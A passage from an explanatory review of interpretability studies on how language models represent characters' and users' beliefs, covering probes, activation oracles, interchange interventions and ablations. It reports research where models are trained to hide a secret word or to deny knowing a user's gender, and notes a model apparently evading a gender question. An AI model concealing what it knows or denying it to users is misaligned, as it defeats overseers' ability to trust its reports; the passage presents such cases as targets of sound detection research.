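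The probe for the character's view scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories. If it had tracked only what was true in the story, it would have got all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong. Its overall accuracy is only slightly above 75%, though, and the ten best heads ranged from 76.5% to 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues found that all ten were statistically significantly above 75%. This is decent evidence that a few heads combine the two facts, although repeatedly dividing the same stories gives less assurance than testing on new ones.

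The joint result is weaker evidence, although it looks more impressive. Its four labels correspond to the four versions of the story, and a linear probe *can* tell those apart when the activations carry the two facts separately. Suppose probes could read the facts of the story from a head with 97% accuracy, and whether Noor saw the swap with 82% accuracy. If the errors were independent, a joint probe could reach 0.97 × 0.82 ≈ 80% even if the model had not inferred what Noor believes.

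When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral ordinary questions, it correctly answered 95% of those about true beliefs but only 33% of those about false ones. So some of its heads seem to carry information about the character's view that its answers don't reflect. OLMo 2's wrong answers about Marta might have a similar explanation. However, the comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and Mistral answered without any.

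The measurement's timing also limits what we can conclude. Zhu and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had read the statement, so it may have inferred Noor's view only at that point. The statement followed the word "Belief", with no indication of whose belief it was. The heads' activations may partly have reflected how well the statement fitted the text before it.

The researchers repeated the probing on ToMi, a benchmark in which characters leave rooms before objects move. Heads that gave accurate probes on one benchmark tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.86 between the accuracies. But these were joint probes, trained separately on each benchmark, and the directions they found were only moderately similar. The results are some evidence that the same heads matter in both kinds of story, and weaker evidence that those heads use one pattern for both.

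### Model size, training and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended this work to twelve models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. They probed the *residual stream*, the list of numbers at each position that every layer adds to, instead of single attention heads. Their probes decoded the all-knowing reader's view with 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights. The character's view was much harder to decode and appeared mainly in the middle layers. Accuracy reached around 80% in Llama 2 13B but only about 60% in Pythia 12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text.

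Probes were more accurate on the versions of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to follow instructions and chat. The best accuracy rose by 20.0 percentage points for the model with 7 billion weights, 11.2 for 13 billion and 5.0 for 70 billion. The paper's text also mentions a gain of up to 29 points for the smallest model, which may refer to individual layers.

Accuracy generally rose with model size, but the exact relationship is uncertain. Bortoletto and colleagues report that accuracy grows with the logarithm of size in the original Llama 2 models and linearly with size in the chat versions. Each claim rests on three models, and many curves can fit three steadily rising points.

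Some of the probes scored well below 50%, which is odd because even a useless probe should get about half the answers right. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to *overfitting*, where a probe learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. They left these scores unchanged and note that Zhu and colleagues' code raised such scores to 50%.

One possible cause is that the training and test sets both included versions of the same story. If the activations simply add up the two facts, a linear probe that fits three versions of a story will get the fourth wrong. Researchers could prevent this by keeping all versions of a story in the same set.

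A large model gives a probe thousands of numbers to work with, so Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls to check whether it might be finding accidental patterns:

- They shuffled the labels at random and trained the probes again. Accuracy fell to chance.
- They compressed the activations to a much smaller set of numbers that captured most of their variation. Probes usually kept most of their accuracy.

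The second control is more useful. Nothing can predict random labels for new stories, so the first control would give chance accuracy on a held-out test however much the probe had memorised. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and every other feature of the story, including what the character saw. The controls therefore make it less likely that the probe's size alone explains the result, but they don't rule out that the probe reads a feature correlated with belief, although Bortoletto and colleagues suggest they do.

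They also tested four changes in wording. Accuracy on the character's view generally fell when they added ten random tokens, added a statement from an unrelated story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. It rose when they explicitly stated what the character had believed at first, perhaps partly because this made clear whose belief was at issue. Accuracy on the reader's view stayed high with all four changes.

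Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs are "brittle". That is plausible, but a probe reads activations at one position, and extra text could move the information elsewhere or change its form. A person could probably still answer the same question after reading ten random words, so it would be worth checking whether the model's answers deteriorate as much as the probe's.

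### Beliefs in videos

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed two models that process video as well as text. They made 1,296 pairs of short videos and descriptions in which two coloured triangles move between three rooms. In a typical story, the yellow triangle sees the white one enter the red room and then goes into the green room. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. The yellow triangle can see this move if it has left its door open. Otherwise, it still believes the white triangle is in the red room.

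Li and colleagues found many attention heads from the middle layers onwards that seemed to carry yellow's view. They show the accuracies as colour maps, without exact numbers; guessing would score 50%. The models' own answers were poor. For example, LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly only 0.8% of the time when given the video and text.

This contrast is less striking than it seems because the probes could have succeeded without detecting beliefs. In the true-belief stories, yellow's belief matches the facts, so a probe could succeed by detecting only the facts. In the false-belief stories, the positive examples showed what yellow could see and the negative ones showed everything, so a probe could separate them by detecting which video the model had received. That may be why so many more heads appeared to encode the character's view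 here than in Mistral.

The researchers also probed beliefs about beliefs, such as where white thinks that yellow thinks white is. For these, they used a better design, comparing correct and incorrect statements while keeping the video's point of view the same. Still, the study adds less support for internal belief tracking than its colour maps suggest.

### What a high accuracy can hide

A probe can succeed for several reasons even if the model doesn't represent the character's belief, and each calls for a different control:

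| Worry | Useful control |
|---|---|
| The probe works out the belief itself | Use a small linear probe, and try the same probe on an untrained copy of the network |
| The best of many heads did well by luck | Choose the head on one set of stories and report its accuracy on another |
| The probe reads something that goes along with belief | Test it on stories where the two come apart |
| The model never uses the information | Change the activations and see whether its answers change |

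The untrained copy has the same structure, but its weights are still random. If a probe does just as well on it, training hasn't added anything that the probe detects. This check matters most for more powerful probes. Zhu and colleagues found that a small neural network decoded beliefs better than a linear probe did. The extra accuracy could come from a more complicated pattern in the model, or from the probe itself combining "Noor saw the swap" with "the pitcher contains almond milk".

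The third worry is the most serious for these studies. In the BigToM stories they used, the character either notices the change or doesn't, so her belief always matches what she last noticed. A probe for "what she last saw" would therefore give the same results as a probe for "what she believes". We could tell the two apart by training the probe on stories about seeing and testing it, unchanged, on stories in which Ben phones Anna to tell her the new colour. If it stayed accurate, the probe would more likely be reading something like the shared record of what she thinks.

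*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows this problem clearly in a different task. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of a model to hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Probes could identify the word with near-perfect accuracy, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But activations from the same copy were in both the training and test sets, so the probes might have recognised the copy instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this and don't treat the result as proof that probes can read the word itself.

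Better stories can't resolve the last concern in the table. To find out whether Mistral uses the information in these heads, researchers have to change the heads' activations. Such experiments sometimes show that an edit has its effect through something other than the distinction a probe decoded.

### Systems that describe activations in words

Each probe also tests for only one property, so it can miss information that the model stores in a form nobody thought to look for. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to take activations as input and answer any question about them in words. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as *LatentQA*. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them *activation oracles*.

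An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights that the researchers train. To ask it about Anna, they would first run the original model on the story and record its activations at one or more tokens. They would then give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "What colour does Anna think the cup is?" At an early layer, they add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders:

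h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖).

Here *v* is the recorded activation, *h* is the oracle's own activation, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but rescales it to the length of *h*. If *h* has length 50 and *v* has length 200, the oracle receives *v* scaled to a quarter of its length. Pan and colleagues replaced *h* entirely. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that replacement made the activations at these positions grow about 100,000-fold during Karvonen and colleagues' training.

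Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions that a model had received, such as what tone it should adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received

Researchers know the right answer in every case, so they can train the oracle by ordinary next-token prediction. Testing the oracle is harder, because it could score well just by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from the reconstruction. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

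Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles mainly on facts that never appear in the text. Some of the models had been trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite food, and the oracle was given activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low in absolute terms, but they show that oracles can sometimes retrieve information that isn't in the text.

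*Natural-language autoencoders* don't need a list of correct answers. Bersia and Gaintseva describe one part that turns an activation into words and another that turns those words back into an activation. Researchers can then compare the rebuilt activation with the original. A close match shows that the description preserves information about the activation, but its claims may not all be true as a human reader would understand them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) expect this method to become a better way to begin training oracles than predicting nearby tokens.

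### How an oracle's answer differs from a self-report

An oracle's answer and a self-report can have the same wording, such as "Anna thinks the cup is blue," but researchers get them in different ways.

Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model about its own state can change that state. With an oracle, researchers record the activations first and then put the question to a separate copy of the model, so the question can't affect what they recorded. This would let them examine what the model had computed about Anna before anybody mentioned her belief.

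The oracle also doesn't need the original model to detect or report what it represents. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, models had been trained to tailor their answers to a user of a particular gender and to deny knowing the gender when asked. The oracle could still usually identify the gender from their activations, whereas a self-report would have given the trained denial.

An oracle's answer is still text written by a language model. The oracle is trained to give correct answers about activations, which is an advantage over a chatbot that imitates how people talk about their minds. But it may rely on general knowledge where the activations are unclear, and its answers don't show when it has done this. Researchers therefore need to test its answers against known states, as they do with self-reports.

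### Oracles that are wrong, silent or guessing

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer with little basis. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle's stated confidence helps identify its wrong answers. They used four oracles that named the secret word correctly in 17% to 65% of cases. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. In one pair of examples where the word was "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both its right and its wrong answer.

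Repeating the question worked better. When the researchers sampled twenty answers to each question in that pair, 75% agreed on the right answer to the first and only 10% agreed on the wrong answer to the second. Bauer and colleagues found something similar with ten samples. Individual answers were 46.6% accurate. Keeping only answers on which at least 80% of the samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases.

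Torrielli and colleagues recommend having the oracle score each possible answer when researchers can list them all. This method gave the highest accuracy and the best separation of right from wrong answers. It would suit the cup story well, where the only plausible answers are "blue" and "red".

Yes-or-no questions need more care because some oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question, as Bauer and colleagues found. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared a case where the correct answer was "yes" with one where it was "no", the oracle gave "yes" a relatively higher score in the first case about 83% of the time. Its scores therefore contained useful information that its written answers did not show. If this oracle answered "no" to "Does Anna think the cup is blue?",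 the answer would tell us little on its own.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. For one model, Torrielli and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% of the time with activations from halfway. An oracle may therefore miss a belief because it was given activations from the wrong layer.

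Oracles can also learn to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva expected that an oracle trained on activations from a model with a particular secret word would become especially good at finding that word. In the setting with the clearest effect, the opposite happened:

| Training of the oracle | Named the secret word exactly |
|---|---|
| On the original model, without a secret word | 94% |
| On a model with a different secret word | 71% |
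| On a model with the same secret word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. A likely explanation is that these oracles learned to ignore the word because it was in nearly all of their training examples and seldom helped with the answers. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse all requests for the word. If something similar happened with beliefs, an oracle trained on activations that always contained some belief about the user might learn not to mention it.

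The biggest problem in Anna's case would be that the oracle could guess from context. The activations from the end of the story may well encode that she left and that Ben repainted the cup. An oracle that recovers these facts can infer her belief itself and correctly answer "blue", even if the original model never inferred it. We would then have learned about the oracle's theory of mind rather than the model's.

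Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce such guessing through better training questions. They had another model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle then received activations from the first part. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means chance. The new oracles gave less vague answers but still often made things up.

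For a false-belief story, researchers could give the same question to a model that has only the text. The oracle would need to predict what the original model says about Anna better than the text-only model does, especially where the original model is wrong. This test is imperfect because the oracle is a copy of the original model and may make the same mistakes when it reasons from the same facts. It would be more informative to change the pattern for Anna's belief and leave the story alone, because the oracle's answer should then change too.

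The main tests in these papers on oracles cover secret words, hidden instructions, facts about invented people, a model's own reasoning and similar topics. None of them checks an oracle's answer against a belief that the model ascribes to another agent. Karvonen and colleagues mention the closest work, a system by Choi and colleagues that describes what a model believes about its user. But a description such as "The model thinks the user is a doctor" doesn't include what the user believes. For now, an oracle could help researchers decide where to look for Anna's belief, but a probe with well-matched stories tests more reliably whether it is there.

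## Changing activations to find how others' beliefs are tracked

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one story into another to test whether the model uses the information that a probe can read.

### Copying part of one story into another

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, describe the method with a story about a cup:

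1. The model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and says that she thinks it is blue. This is the target story.
2. It separately reads a donor story in which the colour is red, and the researchers record its activations.
3. The researchers run the target story again. At one layer and position, they overwrite a small part of the activations with the same part from the donor.
4. If the model now answers "red", that part carried something the answer depends on.

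The part they copy is usually a *subspace*, which consists of a few directions in a list of thousands of numbers. Let *t* be the target's activations, *d* the donor's, and *P* the operation that keeps only what lies along the chosen directions. The new activations are

t′ = t − P(t) + P(d).

If the target's activations were (3, 5), the donor's were (8, 1), and the subspace covered only the first number, the result would be (8, 5). In a real model, each direction usually combines many numbers.

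A change from "blue" to "red" doesn't prove that the researchers copied Anna's belief. They could get the same change by overwriting everything at the last layer, which just copies the finished answer, or by overwriting the word "blue" at the first layer, which in effect edits the story. An intervention is much more informative when a hypothesis predicts an answer that is right for neither story.

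### How Llama finds the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, ran such interventions on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Bob believes the bottle contains beer. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown", unless the story adds that he can observe Carla's actions.

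The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The three models answered 88–96% of questions correctly without sentences about who could observe whom, and 91–97% with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 72% correctly without them and 31% with them.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the models use *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, goes to the position where the model needs that information. Attention heads compare the pointer with the addresses and fetch whatever sits beside the one that matches. The weight a head gives to an earlier word is proportional to

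exp(q·k ÷ √n),

where *q* comes from the pointer, *k* from the address, and *n* is the length of these two lists of numbers. If the expression in brackets is 5 for the right word and 1 for a wrong one, the right word gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much weight.

For Bob and the bottle, the process would go like this:

1. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story, so Bob is "first character" and beer is "first drink". These labels are *ordering identifiers*.
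2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle beside the label "first drink". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, their labels also reach the last position in the prompt. The two sets match, so the model fetches "first drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
3. In the *answer lookback*, it uses "first drink" to find the word with that label and fetches "beer".
4. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model gives that sentence a label too. It later uses this label to fetch information about Carla, so that its answer about Bob can take account of what she did. This is the *visibility lookback*.

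The best evidence concerns the third step. The right answer to the target story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the donor story, the characters and containers came in the opposite order, the drinks were new, and the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time:

| Layer | Answer after copying | What the activations seem to carry |
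|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The label "first drink", which picks out beer in the target story |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" is wrong for both stories, so the model probably gave that answer because the copied activations directed it to the first drink. Copying from the later layers produced the donor's drink in all 80 cases. Both effects appeared even when the researchers copied the whole list of activations rather than a chosen subspace.

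In a further experiment, the researchers changed the labels at the characters and containers. This alone had little effect, as we would expect if the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model switched to the other drink.

For the visibility lookback, the donor story differed in whether the character could observe the other's actions. Copying the activations at the sentence stating this changed the model's answer up to layer 23, and copying those at the question changed it after layer 31. Between these layers, copying either set alone did not change the answer, but copying both did. A lookback would produce this gap, because changing only one copy of the label means the two copies no longer match. Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves the observed character's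 ordering identifier at this step, but they call this speculation.

If a model handled Anna's story in the same way, its activations at the end of the prompt would represent something like "first colour" rather than "blue" partway through the network. A probe for colours could miss this. This process would also differ from the shortcut of always naming the first colour, because the model would use Anna and the cup to find the label, and a question about somebody else could lead to a different label.

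The stories limit what this shows about belief. The prompt states that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it, so the experiments show how the model applies a rule given in the prompt. The stories also contain no false beliefs. Each character fills a different container and nobody changes the contents, so a character's belief about a container is either true or absent. In stories without sentences about observing, the model could answer by remembering who filled which container. Only the visibility lookback resembles keeping track of what a character saw.

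The researchers did find signs of the same steps in BigToM, whose stories include false beliefs, and in nearly the same layers. But the subspaces differed between the two sets of stories, which counts against uniformity, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. When stories had three characters, none of the models reliably handled the sentences about who could observe whom. The main experiments also used only questions the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes.

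### One place for the colour, another for the point of view

Steele and colleagues gave models text in which a person's belief conflicts with the facts. The model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the sentences in random order, and then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's actual color. The main tests used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion weights.

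The researchers looked for subspaces with *Distributed Alignment Search*. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a set of directions until copying the donor's activations along them produces the donor's answer as often as possible. They then tested the directions on new combinations of names, objects and colours.

They found what they call a *value slot* at the word that names the colour. Copying activations along its directions changes "blue" to "red". Directions they trained only on questions about Anna's belief kept 89–95% of their effect on questions about the actual cup. The reverse worked about as well, with a low of 85% in OLMo-2. So the slot carries the colour but doesn't determine whether the model gives it as Anna's belief or as a fact.

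That choice depends on activations at the end of the question, where the researchers found what they call a *router*. To separate the point of view from the colour, they used a donor story about a different object in a different colour, such as "Anna believes the bowl is green". They copied part of its activations into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with the actual colour, red. The possible results were:

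- "Green" would mean that they had copied a colour.
- "Blue" would mean that they had copied an instruction to use the believed colour.

The model answered "blue" every time. A router for reality did the opposite, changing answers about Anna's belief to the actual colour. Each router had less than 30% of its usual effect when the researchers used it for the other's task.

They then removed the router's directions from the activations, without copying in anything from another story. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after:

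| Model | Anna's belief | The actual colour |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

The answers shifted towards the other point of view. Removing randomly chosen directions made little difference, so general damage to the model did not cause the shift. The belief result for OLMo-2 is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it answers normally.

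In the stories so far, the text states Anna's belief. Steele and colleagues also used stories where the model has to infer a character's belief. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When they rewrote the story so that Carol saw Ben instead, Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. They changed the text rather than the activations, so this is the same kind of evidence as the controlled story pairs in question tests. The result rules out that the model always names the first or last colour, but not that it follows a rule such as "give the colour used by the painter Carol saw".

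Stated and inferred beliefs seem to be represented in the same place in the activations. In the models without instruction training, directions trained on one kind of belief changed answers about the other with 74–97% of their usual effect. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was 89% one way but only 47% the other way. This looks like part of a shared record, since both stated and inferred beliefs contribute to it. But it is a record of a colour, and the model seems to connect it to Anna's point of view only when the question requires it.

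A preliminary result extends this to nested beliefs, such as what Ben thinks Anna thinks. In one model, directions for ordinary beliefs also controlled nested ones, with 90% of the effect. In a separate test on another model, nested beliefs had their own router.

At the word that names the colour, a linear probe could classify with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, although the slot there didn't select between the two. This information is easy to decode because one colour follows "Anna believes" and the other follows "In reality". So a probe can decode information perfectly from a position even when the component that researchers are studying there doesn't use it.

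The model may still use the information that the probe read. The router needs some way to find the right colour, and this information could serve as an address of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe. Steele and colleagues claim only that the slot doesn't select the point of view.

The main router tests also have only one believer, so they can't distinguish a router that means "give the colour that isn't the actual one" from one that means "give the colour Anna believes". Researchers could separate the two with a story in which Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is actually red.

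### Whether the search creates what it finds

Distributed Alignment Search picks directions because they change the answer as the researchers want, so a high success rate is partly a result of that selection. Sutter and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that if researchers may transform activations in any way, they can match any network to any algorithm, so they learn nothing about how the network works from a successful match. Both of Steele's papers discuss this objection.

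Steele and colleagues allow only straight directions, which rules out the most extreme cases. Even so, copying can change many answers without finding anything meaningful. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper, give these figures for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Directions copied | Answers changed as intended |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
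| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

A reader who saw only the last figure would overestimate how much the search added. This problem is smaller in the belief paper because random directions had almost no effect on the value slot there.

A better safeguard is to test for an effect that the search was not trained to produce. The belief directions also changed answers about reality, and removing the router made the model fail on ordinary questions. Prakash's "beer" result is even safer because it came from copying the whole list of activations, without searching for directions.

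### Is the mechanism about minds?

A belief is only one of several things that can differ from the facts. The cup may be red now but blue in a painting, in a film, yesterday, or if things had gone differently. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues trained a router on one of these contexts and tried it on the others. They measured the result as

transfer = (rate in the new context − rate for random directions) ÷ (rate in the original context − rate for random directions).

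For example, if the router changed 83% of answers in a new context and 100% in its own, and random directions changed 35%, the transfer would be (83 − 35) ÷ (100 − 35) ≈ 0.74. The average was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, which Falcon3 only just reached. Transfer between belief and hypothetical contexts was slightly better than between other kinds of context, so belief was not an exception.

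These results come from models that are not good at working out beliefs. In the belief paper, the same three models did not reliably infer what Carol thought from what she had seen. In the companion paper's router tests, they only had to handle sentences such as "Alice believes the flower is green". The models may therefore be reusing, across contexts, a way of reading sentences about something other than present reality.

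The shared router might also represent little more than "not the actual value". The companion paper leaves open whether a belief and, say, a painting would have separate routers if both appeared in one story. The two might have separate routers, because in larger models the router for what Alice *used to* believe had no effect on answers about what she believes now.

An outdated photograph is a closer comparison to a false belief. If somebody photographs the blue cup before Ben repaints it, the photograph and Anna's belief are both out of date, but only Anna has a mind. Bloom and German noted that young children fail this version too.

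Sahin's undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles stories about beliefs and stories about photographs. Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracked whether an earlier representation differed from the current state of the world. Interventions showed that these heads mattered for both kinds of story. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the model had not memorised the standard stories and did not use a mechanism reserved for minds. The heads could still matter more for one kind of story than the other, and other parts of the model could treat beliefs differently.

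There are two ways to read these results.

On the deflationary reading, the model has a general method for keeping conflicting versions of the facts apart, and "theory of mind" is a misleading name for it. The model can answer a question about what colour Anna thinks the cup is much as it would answer one about the cup's colour in a photograph, without treating her as someone who finds things out, wants things and acts.

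On the constructive reading, attributing a mental state may consist of general operations combined in the right way. The model would have to keep track of who saw what, store a value that differs from the facts, and retrieve it for the right person. A pattern that did this would still represent Anna's belief even if some of its components also handled photographs. We accept that people can have an idea of what Anna thinks even though they presumably use memory and language to work it out.

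I think the constructive reading is right that a representation of a belief doesn't need its own machinery. But the experiments so far mostly test what beliefs and photographs have in common. Beliefs differ from photographs in what changes them and what they cause. If Ben phones Anna, her belief changes, while the photograph stays blue. If she wants a red cup, her belief should affect whether she goes out to buy one.

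Researchers could test these differences in one experiment. Changing the activations that encode the colour Anna believes in should also change the model's predictions about what she will buy. Changing the activations that encode the colour in the photograph should change those predictions only if she has seen the photograph. A model that showed both results would have more than a general store of outdated facts.

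### Steering beliefs instead of copying them

Some researchers use *steering*, which means pushing activations in a chosen direction rather than copying them from another story. Zhu and colleagues found attention heads in Mistral that seemed to carry a character's view, and they also intervened on such representations. According to Prakash and colleagues, this substantially changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions.

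That suggests the heads matter, but steering can also raise a score by making the model ascribe false beliefs more often, so true-belief stories are a necessary control. Steering in random directions is another. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues steered with the average difference between two contexts and changed the answer 48% of the time. Twenty random directions of the same strength changed it between 16% and 58% of the time, so the effect of the chosen direction was not unusual. If they had tested only one random direction, they could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

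In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) study negotiations and attempts at persuasion, where people's desires and intentions matter as well as their beliefs. One copy of a model reads a dialogue, and a second copy receives the first copy's activations from a single layer and answers questions about the speakers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy correctly identified one negotiator's desires 37% of the time when given activations from the first layer, but only 2% of the time when given activations from layer 24.

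Li and colleagues conclude that early layers contain most of the information about mental states. A simpler explanation is that activations in the first layers are still close to the text, so the second copy can recover the dialogue and work out the desires itself. Activation oracles have the same problem. Recovering the dialogue would also explain why the earliest layers do best in these results, while Zhu's and Bortoletto's probes found characters' beliefs mainly in the middle layers.

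They then trained extra weights in the early layers to make the second copy's answers correct. They report that this improved both social reasoning and the quality of the model's dialogue. The method may well be useful, but it doesn't show how the original model represented other people, because training on the right answers could have added information that model lacked.

### Switching parts off

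Another way to test what a component does is to remove it and see which abilities get worse. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes experiments by an AI system that proposes and tests hypotheses about language models. In one set, a model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. The model then has to say either what James believes or where the final is.

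In Pythia-1B, the system found one attention head that mattered mainly for James's belief and three that mattered mainly for the fact. Switching them off gave these results:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on James's belief | Accuracy on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The head for attributed beliefs | 86% → 34% | Still 71% |
| The three heads for facts | Rose to 100% | 78% → 21% |

The model's general ability to predict text barely changed, and switching off random heads had little effect. Amplifying the relevant heads raised accuracy on a mixed set of questions by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest model tested and 3.5 in the largest.

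Wang and colleagues call these *belief heads*, but the text states James's belief outright, so the first head might only help the model repeat what it has read, while the other three help it recall what it learned in training. Without the fact heads, the model would then mostly repeat "Los Angeles", which would explain why its accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%. A useful control would replace James with an out-of-date website that gives the same wrong location.

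A 2025 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* looked for individual weights instead of heads. According to Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, the study traced theory of mind to a tiny share of a model's weights, which were closely tied to how the model handles word order and context. Steele and colleagues also cite this line of work as showing that disturbing such weights worsens theory-of-mind performance. But a model that loses track of word order may be unable to work out who moved the cup, and would then fail the question whether or not it could represent beliefs. To show that the weights matter for belief in particular, researchers would need to find that the model can still answer questions about the plot after they disturb those weights.

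### Saying a colour and using it

An intervention that changes what the model says about Anna may not change how it uses the information. The companion paper tests this, though not with beliefs. The model reads a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. It then must name an object's colour or say who gets it. Steele and colleagues trained one set of directions to change the colour the model names and another to change the recipient it names.

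| Model and directions | Changed the stated colour | Changed the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the recipient | 29% | 100% |

With the first set of directions, Qwen could describe a blue object as red and still give it to Anna, as the rule requires for blue. The separation is much less clear in Falcon3. Each figure comes from a single run, and the story had only one context, so the model didn't have to distinguish a belief from the facts.

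If something similar happens with beliefs, it would help explain why models can say what somebody believes and then choose an action that ignores it. Given this possibility, researchers who find a pattern that controls the answer "Anna thinks it is blue" can't assume that it also controls the model's predictions about what she will do. They have to test both, preferably in larger models and with more varied stories. Apart from the two large Llama models, nearly all these experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, and most of the stories were a few sentences long and built from templates.

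## Checking reports about others against internal measurements

To check the report "I kept track of what Anna saw," researchers would have to compare it with what the model's activations contained when it answered. None of the studies so far has done this for a belief ascribed to a character in a story. The closest comparisons concern the person a model is talking to.

### What a model infers about its user

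Chatbots infer things about their users that the users never stated. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that they could extract a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an open-weight model. They called this internal representation of the user the model's "user model". Most of these attributes aren't mental states, but researchers can still ask whether a model's statements about a user match the information in its activations.

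Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, directly compared models' reports about users with internal measurements. To learn what a model believed about a user without asking it, they first looked at its behaviour. If somebody asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has apparently taken the user to be Japanese. Choi and colleagues call this a *revealed belief*. They collected tens of thousands of examples and trained LatentQA decoders, the forerunners of activation oracles, to state the revealed belief from the activations of two Llama 3.1 models.

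They then used real conversations with people who had given their gender in a survey. For the model with 8 billion weights, the decoder matched the survey 61% of the time and the model's stated guess 56%. For the 70-billion model, the decoder scored 47%, while the model's answers to direct questions scored 26% when free-form and 6% when multiple-choice.

We learn more about the questions than about the decoder from the larger model's results. If nearly all the users were men or women, guessing between the two would be right about half the time, so 47% is unimpressive. But 6% is far too low for honest guessing. The model was probably avoiding the subject, and Choi and colleagues note that gender is a controversial attribute to put into words.

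The smaller model's decoder agreed with its revealed beliefs 73% of the time, more often than it agreed with the survey. We would want this from a decoder of the model's beliefs, since the model can be wrong about a user. But revealed beliefs have problems too. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female. They found only two prompts that worked well for gender in the smaller model, and none in the larger one.

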